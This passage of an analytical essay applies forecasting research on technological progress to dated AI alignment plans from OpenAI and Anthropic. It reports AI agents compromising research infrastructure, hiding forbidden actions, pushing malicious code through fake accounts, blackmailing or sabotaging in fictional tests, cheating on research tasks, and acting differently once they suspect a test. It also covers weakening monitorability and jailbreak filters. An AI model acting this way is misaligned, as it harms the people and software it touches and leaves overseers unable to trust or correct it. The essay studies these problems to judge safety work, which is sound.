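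Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a steady downward trend plus a random shock each year. The shocks don't cancel out, because next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended up. For a forecast *h* years ahead, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is:

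typical error = K × √(A / (1 + θ²))

A = (1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ

K is the typical size of the yearly shock, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. θ describes how far one year's shock carries over into the next, and 0.63 best fitted the errors across all the technologies. In the second bracket, the h term is there because shocks accumulate, and the h²/m term is there because the forecaster may have misjudged the trend, an error that grows every year. A longer record reduces only the error from misjudging the trend.

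Farmer and Lafond's own example is the price of solar panels, which stood at 82 cents per watt in 2013. The trend was a fall of 0.10 a year in the logarithm, or about 10 percent, with K = 0.15 and m = 33. For 2030, h is 17, so h + h²/m is 25.8 and A comes to about 66:

typical error = 0.15 × √(66 / 1.40) ≈ 1.03

The trend alone would lower the logarithm of the price by 17 × 0.10 = 1.7, which takes the price to 15 cents. A typical error of 1.03 in the logarithm is a factor of 2.8 in either direction, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the price will be between 5 and 42 cents. There is about a 5 percent chance that the price will not fall at all, since progress would have to fall short of the trend by 1.7, or 1.65 typical errors.

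Because a roadmap sets dates, forecast error is more useful when expressed in years. Dividing the error by the yearly trend converts it to years of normal progress. The last column below does this for forecasts ten years ahead, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates for each technology.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Yearly shock (K) | Typical error after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
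| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.3 years |
| Memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | 4.1 years |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 5.6 years |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 7.3 years |

Fast progress does not make dates reliable. DNA sequencing improved faster than any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's collection, but also the most erratically, and they found that faster-improving technologies generally improve more erratically. The sequencing figure is the roughest of the four because it rests on only 13 years of data.

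Extrapolating past progress might have predicted chip feature sizes about as well as the roadmap did. The table's error of 2.3 years on a ten-year forecast corresponds to slip ratios between about 0.8 and 1.2, and the roadmap's dates for feature size scored between 0.75 and 1.0. The comparison is loose because cost and feature size are different quantities. The roadmap was still worth writing, because suppliers couldn't use a trend line to decide which insulating film to develop.

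Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that were not clearly improving, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Every technology in the collection was already on sale, so each had a working method and something to count. Fusion power has no cost curve because nobody has sold any. These studies therefore show that dates can be fairly reliable for technologies with those features, but they can't show how reliable dates are for technologies without them.

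### Three objections

The most serious objection is that eight cases cannot support conclusions about eight features. Eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways, but the comparison has only ten rows. Four of the features are present in every success, so the table cannot show which of them matters most or whether one alone explains the successes. The successes are also not independent, since two of the three are about reading DNA. Mullins had 423 forecasts for the statistical analysis and only six attributes, and still could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

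The objection means that the features can't be ranked, but a single case can still refute a general claim about them. NIF shows that a project with money, a clear unit and planners who do the work can still miss its date, and the genome project shows that a budget shortfall need not cause a delay.

It is also much easier to recognise a helpful feature once the result is known. These features are on the list because people had already used them to explain the same successes and failures, and the scores themselves depend on judgement. A feature that matches all three successes is therefore weaker evidence than the odds suggest, even though three yeses placed at random over ten rows would match them only once in 120 tries. Muehlhauser (2019) makes a related complaint in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that very few of the larger studies allow confident conclusions about what made some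 forecasts more accurate than others, because the researchers compared whatever forecasts existed instead of running an experiment.

One defence against hindsight is to look for people who pointed to each feature in advance. The 1988 genome committee pointed to divisible work, the JASON reviewers to NIF's untested calculations, and G. Dan Hutcheson to the money behind larger wafers. But other well-informed people were wrong, like David Baltimore about the genome, and choosing whom to quote still depends on knowing the outcome.

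Some of these features are easier to judge without hindsight than others. Planners can check in advance whether a method has ever worked and how long a test takes. It is harder to judge whether a programme will have substitutes, because the ones it ends up needing may not exist yet. In 1990 the genome planners could hope for better sequencers, but they could not have known that the capillary machine would be one of them.

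Another objection is that a roadmap can cause the progress it predicts. If chipmakers were on time because everyone worked to the published dates, their low slip ratios are evidence of good coordination, not good forecasting. This is probably partly true. But the forecasts for clock speeds and 450-millimetre wafers were also published, and they failed. Steady progress may not require a published roadmap either. Nagy and colleagues found that beer and offshore gas pipelines also got cheaper at a fairly steady rate, and brewers are unlikely to have been following an international roadmap.

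Which explanation is right may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a date, but it matters more to anyone who wants to copy the method. If the dates themselves caused much of the progress, another field could speed itself up by publishing some. If they mostly described an existing trend, a field without one would gain little from publishing dates and would miss them.

### What remains

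Of the eight features, having a working method has the best support. It distinguishes the schedules in the comparison that held from those that slipped, and it is the clearest difference between NIF's equipment and its ignition date. It also fits the finding that forecasts do better in fields with a trend to extend. The evidence for having substitutes comes mainly from one good contrast, between feature sizes and EUV. The evidence for using similar pieces comes from thousands of construction projects, but familiarity might explain those results as well, and the pieces have to be useful separately. Short cycles plausibly help, but none of the larger studies tested them.

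It seems that a programme can fail for lack of money, but that having enough does not guarantee success. The records of forecasts and overruns give no reason to think that dates are more reliable when a programme has rivals or when the planners do the work themselves, though neither idea has had a fair test.

Most of the late rows have slip ratios between about 2 and 3, so a planner setting a date for something nobody has ever done could reasonably start by doubling the first estimate. These ratios don't establish a general rule, because famous delays like these are probably longer than usual and several of the ratios are still rising.

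## Dated plans in AI alignment research

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. Few public plans in the field give dates for results, and the clearest ones come from two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies set most of these dates less than two years ago, and several have not yet arrived.

### What the research is for

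Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting a large neural network slightly, over and over, until its output is closer to what they want, rather than by writing the rules it follows. The result is too complicated for anyone to read. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) considers the fundamental difficulty to be generalisation, which means that a model that behaves well in training must also behave well in situations unlike those it was trained on. Pachocki gives an example from an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training.

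A common training method rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, so it works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. For systems much smarter than their raters, researchers need other evidence. They can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or examine the model's internal activity, an approach called interpretability.

The table contains three kinds of milestone. A research output is a tool, a method or a report. A capability is a kind of work that an AI system can do. A safety milestone is met when a danger is under control. A company can deliver research outputs and capabilities on time without making its models safer.

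| Milestone | What it promises | Announced | Due | Published test | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Safety | July 2023 | July 2027 | Convince other researchers | Not reached |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | Capability | October 2025 | September 2026 | Defined on completion | Reached, by OpenAI's measurements |
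| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | Capability | October 2025 | March 2028 | None | Not yet due |
| Anthropic: interpretability that detects most model problems | Research output | 2025 | "By 2027" | None | Not reached |
| Anthropic: systematic alignment assessments | Research output | February 2026 | October 2026 | Several conditions | Partly met, then retired |

### Superalignment

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead a new team.

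AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then use it to do the remaining alignment research. To build that system, the researchers needed a way for AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. They also planned to automate searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside the network, and to test those searches on models they had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

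OpenAI said in a footnote that a solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. This test of completion is better than none because it makes outsiders the judges, but it leaves open who belongs to the community and how many members have to agree.

The company also promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over the four years. This was a fixed amount, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. According to Fortune (2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team never received it. By then Sutskever and Leike had left, and OpenAI had dissolved the team about ten months into the four years. The company could answer that it pledged the computing power to the problem, not to one team, and that it had always expected other teams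 to contribute, but it would have to show where the computing power went.

Dissolving the team doesn't remove the deadline. By December 2026, 41 of the 48 months had passed, and Pachocki had written in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which conflicts with its earlier schedule because it is eight months after the deadline for the work that such a researcher was supposed to do. If the company keeps to its original approach and meets its new date, the slip ratio will already be about 1.2 when the automated researcher starts work.

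The four-year estimate therefore never had a fair test, much like the dates in the 1976 fusion plan. But the fusion planners depended on Congress for funding, whereas OpenAI set the date and controlled the computing power itself.

### An intern by September

In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave dates for two AI systems that could do AI research. He said it was "plausible" to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). In a post the next day, he called these dates internal goals and added, "We may totally fail at this goal" (copied in Kellogg, *Bluesky Thread*, 2025).

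OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6, 2026 that, by the company's own measurements, it had its research intern. That took a little over ten months of a planned eleven, for a slip ratio of about 0.9. OpenAI defined a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's post had given only a job title, a date and a quantity of hardware, "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (the chips that run AI models). The 2026 announcement doesn't give the number of chips. Because OpenAI published its definition together with the result, the announcement is weak evidence that the company hit a target it had fixed in advance, though the definition is a reasonable description of what an intern does.

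The supporting figures show heavy use more clearly than they show research ability. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured the agents' running time, not their output. The success rates are more informative, and they generally rose between January and July on tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is compatible with working "under human direction". OpenAI also found that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so tasks lasting several days presumably need even more.

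OpenAI connects these goals to alignment on the grounds that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. In the same announcement, it warns that safety work may not keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. On July 20, seven weeks before it announced the intern, OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Anyone who counted the intern as progress on alignment would be recording a success in the same summer as this breach.

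### Interpretability by 2027

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company's goal is to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bets that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability will become a true "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. The MRI may be more ambitious than the 2027 goal, but the two are similar enough that the goal looks several years more optimistic than the forecast.

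Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he wanted to be able to inspect such systems before anyone deployed them. The earlier date therefore seems to reflect when people would need the tool more than how long it would take to build. James Watson also had non-scientific reasons for giving the genome project 15 years, but they led him to a longer schedule.

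Individual neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so Anthropic's researchers used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons that each stand for one concept. They found more than 30 million of these in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. By that estimate, they had found at most about 3 percent.

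He gave no test for the 2027 goal, and "most model problems" is hard to check because nobody knows how many problems a model has. A better goal could be based on one of Anthropic's own experiments, in which one group of researchers deliberately put a flaw into a model and several other teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. If Anthropic had promised a success rate over many planted flaws, outsiders could have checked whether it met that rate, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

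"By 2027" is also ambiguous. On a strict reading, the goal was due before the end of 2026, and on a generous one, Anthropic has another year. Anthropic has not yet produced the tool. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, describes monitoring a model's internal activity as a technique that researchers urgently need to improve, evaluate and put to use.

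The update also describes a change of direction at Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly tried to understand networks completely, by breaking them into components and working out how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do harder tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another is that AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude models, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

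This change doesn't mean that Anthropic has given up on detecting problems. Looking for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words is close to what Amodei asked for, and it may not require a complete understanding of the network. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar, earlier move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring its progress by experiment.

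In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the view that the more ambitious programme was too hard. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix up unrelated concepts. In an old image-recognition model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, Amodei's goal is closer than it looked, but researchers would still have to show that understanding most neurons lets them detect most problems.

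### Anthropic's safety roadmap

The plan most like a conventional roadmap is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is much more modest. Anthropic published it in February 2026 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes the policy's description of the roadmap's goals as "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic hoped that publishing the goals would act as a "forcing function" that pushed many departments to work on the same thing at the same time.

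Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the old wording, including each target date and, for most goals, how confident the company was, so readers can score goals that are no longer on the list. Five of the seven below date from February 19, 2026, and the other two from April 2.

| Goal | Due | Result | Slip ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | April 1 | March 29 | 0.9 |
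| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1 | By April 2 | 1.0 |
| List what an isolated research network would need | May 15 | September 30 | 4.2 |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1 | By July 8 | 1.1 or less |
| Prototype a way to trace output to a particular model | September 30 | September 30 | 1.0 |
| Make alignment assessments systematic | October 1 | Partly met, retired October 19 | – |
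| Outdo outside hackers at getting past safety filters | January 1, 2027 | October 6 | 0.7 |

This is a good record for punctuality, but most of the goals were easy to set dates for. Anthropic had to write a report, choose some projects or publish proposals, and it was "highly confident" about two of these. The 4.2 figure looks large because the original plan allowed only six weeks. In May the company moved the date to September 30, saying it had shifted people to more urgent security work, and it met the new date. The archive shows both the original and revised dates.

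The last goal in the table required real research, and Anthropic had warned that progress might be hard to predict. The company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give forbidden help, such as with biological weapons. The goal was an internal method at least as good as all of those outsiders together. Anthropic compared an automated system with the best human entries on eight questions, across three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had taken weeks to months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had set the test eight months earlier and published the numbers.

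That success concerns misuse by people. The roadmap had only one goal under alignment, the one Anthropic retired. That goal required the company to check its models and a sample of their training data against Claude's constitution, a document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The goal also required thorough tests of the company's own arguments that its models were safe, probably by seeing whether the assessments could catch deliberately misaligned models.

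Anthropic did much of this. It assesses models against the constitution and uses interpretability evidence in all its recent reports on new models. But it tested its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routine checks of the training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason if the checks could have found a problem. The company did not set a new date, and neither did the genome planners who dropped their training target in 1993.

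Meeting the goal in full would have meant only that Anthropic was checking its models properly. The goal's text also includes a safety result, that Claude should rarely commit egregious violations of the constitution in real use unless someone deliberately tricks it, but Anthropic called this a long-term aim and gave it no date.

The roadmap also contains a deadline that depends on progress in AI. Anthropic thinks its systems might automate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have finished most of its goals by then. Those goals still include consistent alignment audits, although the roadmap no longer has a dated goal for them. The five remaining dated goals run from a policy proposal on independent evaluators, due on December 15, 2026, to a broad improvement in security, due on July 1, 2027.

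### Why so many agendas have no dates

Nobody seems to have counted how many alignment agendas lack dates. Even in documents that discuss dated plans, most of the dates are for things other than alignment. Pachocki's essay, for instance, describes alignment as OpenAI's most urgent research problem but doesn't predict when anyone will solve it.

Researchers rarely say why they leave dates out, but some of their writing suggests a reason. Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and he doubts that people can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Without such a theory, researchers have to train a model to find out how it behaves, and they can't calculate how many attempts they will need. Physicists at the National Ignition Facility had simulations to base a date on, but the simulations were misleading.

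Dates are also difficult to set because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* considers scenarios in which making AI systems safe is anywhere from easy to extremely difficult, and no single date would suit them all. The Superalignment announcement also predicted that the team's research priorities would "evolve substantially", which makes it risky to set dates for intermediate steps.

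Anthropic has given two reasons for not replacing a dated goal. In May 2026 it said a new date for its work on customer data would add nothing, because other internal processes would keep that work moving. In October it said it wanted more time to think about which alignment goals were most effective. The second reason is good if a badly chosen target would waste effort. But in both cases the company also avoids being scored against a new date, and outsiders can't check the internal processes.

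Some researchers would rather set conditions for developing more powerful models than set dates for safety research. Pachocki wants widely mandated "safety bars" that developers would have to clear before continuing. Outside auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce them. Safety researchers could then take as long as they needed, because developers would have to wait to build more powerful models.

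OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows how a condition can have less effect than it seems to. The company restricted work on its new model, Astra, after finding preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Researchers then used more computing power on other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

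## Which of these features alignment agendas share

Alignment research has several of the features that accompanied on-time progress in other fields. Its experiments are short, researchers can divide the work, and money is available. But the field has only part of a working method and no agreed unit for measuring progress.

Interpretability and three other agendas cover much of alignment research. Training for good character is meant to give a model values and reasons that it will apply in new situations. Work on oversight is meant to let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise systems more capable than themselves. The goal of work on formal guarantees is a mathematical proof that a system cannot behave in certain ways.

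| Agenda | Working method | Agreed unit | Similar pieces | Short cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | part | no | part | yes |
| Training for good character | part | part | part | yes |
| Oversight of stronger models | part | part | part | yes |
| Formal guarantees | no | part | part | yes |

These scores are judgements, and the ones for formal guarantees are the least certain.

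### Methods that work on some of today's models

Developers can already make a model measurably safer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut its blackmail rate in a fictional test from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. But nobody has made a model, on any scale, that reliably behaves well in untried situations even when it is smarter than the people checking it. Chipmakers in the 1990s, by contrast, already had working transistors of the size they planned for 2010.

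Researchers also can't yet predict what a given kind of training will do. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models developed different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. The choice of documents is therefore another way for developers to shape a model and another possible source of error.

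Research on overseeing stronger models relies on stand-ins, such as a small model teaching a larger one. Formal guarantees are further behind because nobody has precisely defined what it means for a model to act as intended, so there is no claim to prove yet.

### Scores can improve without the property

Geneticists could track progress by counting bases, and fusion physicists can track it by measuring energy. Alignment researchers have many tests but no common unit for combining the results. Calling a model aligned is a claim about everything it might do, and each test samples only a few situations.

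Kutasov and colleagues ran an experiment in which a model's test score improved, but the property the test was meant to measure mostly did not. In their tests, a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resisted the temptation lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much material it fell to about 1 percent.

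A team with a milestone of 2 percent would have announced success at that point, yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Training on conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice worked better. These conversations look quite unlike the tests, but they produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an audit. A test score therefore seems more trustworthy when the training didn't resemble the test. This is a problem for anyone writing a roadmap, because publishing a target gives developers a reason to train for it.

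Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them, whereas a plasma behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that when AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment test.

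The evidence on how much this matters is mixed:

- In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark (a standard test) of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7 percent of attempts instead of 34. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate only went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.
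- At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for raised or lowered its score substantially, depending on whether the description was right.
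- Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases in which a model privately treated an audit as a test and let that affect a real choice. It found signs of this in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The company gave little idea of how the choices changed, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

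Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests that tests can make a model look either better or worse than it is, so there is no simple correction, such as setting a stricter target.

Test awareness also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into real software and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated for AISI and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think nothing is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models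 have behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of the test. Until such questions are settled, a falling rate of misbehaviour is only weak evidence that a programme is on schedule.

### A candidate unit

The nearest thing to a common unit comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They studied ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, and measured each with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark they calculated:

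share of gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

Chen and colleagues then took the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60 percent but scores zero here, so a method can't do well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the others. The best methods closed between 26 percent of the gap, for flattery, and 96 percent, for exploiting loopholes in a goal. They also improved results on a hidden benchmark. When the researchers targeted only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

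This is an advance on single tests, but it measures improvement rather than safety. If one model goes from 60 to 96 points out of 100 and another goes from 90 to 99, both have closed 90 percent of the gap, but the first is still four times as far from a perfect score. The unit also leaves out failures that have no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have one.

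### Short experiments, divided work and money

In Chen and colleagues' study, AI agents did the research. They tried 1,601 methods, each of which took about 30 minutes to train on one chip, and a whole search lasted up to 48 hours. By comparison, physicists at the National Ignition Facility had completed only 37 implosions with frozen fuel by the end of 2012. The agents' research cycles may get longer, though, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would need many such runs to study them.

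The work is also easy to divide, since five agents worked on each failure in parallel and shared their results. But fixing one failure can make another worse, and in this respect alignment is more like ITER's vessel than like the genome. When Chen and colleagues moved to a more capable model, they therefore had the agents treat all ten failures together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one.

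Money is less of an obstacle than it was for fusion in the 1980s. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, and the UK government also funds research through the Alignment Project. A rich company can still leave an agenda short of resources, as OpenAI reportedly did when it withheld computing power from its Superalignment team.

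Substitutes are harder to judge. If interpretability fails, developers might still rely on character training or on monitoring what agents do, but these approaches can weaken together. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Alignment also has no unit of measurement, and a substitute is useful only if people can tell whether it worked. Chipmakers could replace EUV with older light sources because anyone could measure the printed lines.

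### On schedule but too late

Geneticists had a fixed amount of human DNA to sequence, whereas alignment researchers are working on systems that keep changing. They need a method before developers build the systems that require it, so their real deadline depends on how quickly AI advances.

The slip ratio measures how well a team forecasts its own work, but alignment methods also need to be ready before the systems they are meant for are in use. Suppose a team promises a way to supervise a certain kind of agent by March 2028 and delivers it that month, for a slip ratio of 1.0. If companies began using such agents in September 2027, the method is still six months late. A team with the same deadline that finished in June 2028 would have a worse ratio, but it would be in time if companies didn't start using the agents until 2029.

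Something like this may already be happening. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk. Developers could postpone the deadline by waiting, but a company that waits alone may lose its lead to a rival.

Researchers may also have to reach the same alignment milestone again when models change. For example, a monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning may fail on a later model that writes down less of its reasoning.

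### Could AI researchers compress the schedule?

The strongest evidence that alignment milestones could arrive much earlier than planned comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers were solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and at least 68 times the average rate for that period. A forecast based on the earlier rate would have greatly underestimated this progress. If alignment research sped up even a tenth as much, a 20-year plan would take about three years.

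Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, though, because a computer can check the answers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November. The proof came with 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. Mathematics is also cumulative, as djbinder notes, since a theorem stays proved, whereas a finding about one AI model may not hold for the next.

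Most alignment results have no such check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, such as judging what an experiment implies about a model's safety. Human approval of an answer does not show that it is correct, so AI systems trained on such approval to do research could repeat the same mistake without anyone noticing. Even if each piece of work were sound, people could make mistakes when combining the pieces into a judgement that a model is safe.

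Formal guarantees don't avoid this, even though AI is now so good at proofs. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, and people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) raises this point about the 372 results that OpenAI released in October. This is usually a modest job for a theorem, but for an AI system that acts in the world, most of the difficulty is in stating the intention precisely.

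Supporters of automation reply that researchers can turn some alignment problems into tasks that can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Better methods of this kind might also help train AI systems to judge fuzzy work, which would answer part of Bowkis and colleagues' objection.

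The results were weaker outside the original task. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code, and one of their leading ideas brought no significant gain on a full-sized Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agents also cheated. On one task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher.

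Chen and colleagues' study, four months later, came closer to real use. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, which covered only the ten chosen failures. The agents also beat 28 experienced human researchers, although the humans had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas.

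Both studies suggest that AI can greatly speed up the search for methods once somebody has built a good test. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing tests is becoming the bottleneck. A simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose designing and checking tests takes a third of a project's time, and AI makes everything else a hundred times faster:

new duration = 1/3 + (2/3)/100 ≈ 0.34 of the old one

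The project then finishes about three times as fast rather than a hundred times as fast. Nobody knows the real share, and AI will presumably help with tests too. But people need some reason to trust the tests an AI designs, which brings back the original problem.

Using AI to speed up alignment research doesn't necessarily make the deadline easier to meet, because the same systems can also speed up work on more capable models. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. AI systems that do research are a good reason to expect earlier dates for problems that already have a reliable measure of progress, but a much weaker reason to expect an early date for alignment as a whole.

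### Rewriting one goal as a milestone

AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". A company might turn this definition into a goal by promising that its agents will reliably act as intended by the end of 2027, but nobody could score that promise. Below is an invented version that someone could score.

| Part | Wording |
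| --- | --- |
| Unit | Share of tasks in which an agent breaks a limit stated in its instructions |
| Target | Below 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence |
| Test | Outsiders write 3,000 tasks that tempt the agent to break a limit, and keep them secret |
| Check | Outsiders also review 3,000 randomly chosen tasks from real use, against the same target |
| Date | December 31, 2027 |
| Condition | Until an agent passes, the company does not let it work unattended for more than a day |

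The target determines how many tasks the outsiders need. If an agent breaks a limit in a fraction *p* of tasks, and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, that chance falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 tasks, so the agent has to complete all 3,000 without a violation. To allow one violation, the outsiders would need about 4,700 tasks.

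The agents are also checked in real use because they may recognise the written tasks as tests. The condition deals with the moving deadline, because the company can miss the date but can't use the riskier agents in the meantime.

The rewriting loses a good deal. It reduces "as intended" to obeying stated limits, but OpenAI's agents have already followed a rule while going against the spirit of their training. The unit counts trivial and catastrophic violations equally. The target is also loose for a popular product. At a million tasks a day, a rate just below 1 in 1,000 would allow almost 1,000 violations daily, and demonstrating a rate below 1 in a million would take 3 million tasks without a violation. An agent that behaves well until it gets an unusual opportunity could pass both the test and the check. A pass also applies to only one model, so the company would have to repeat the whole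 exercise for the next.

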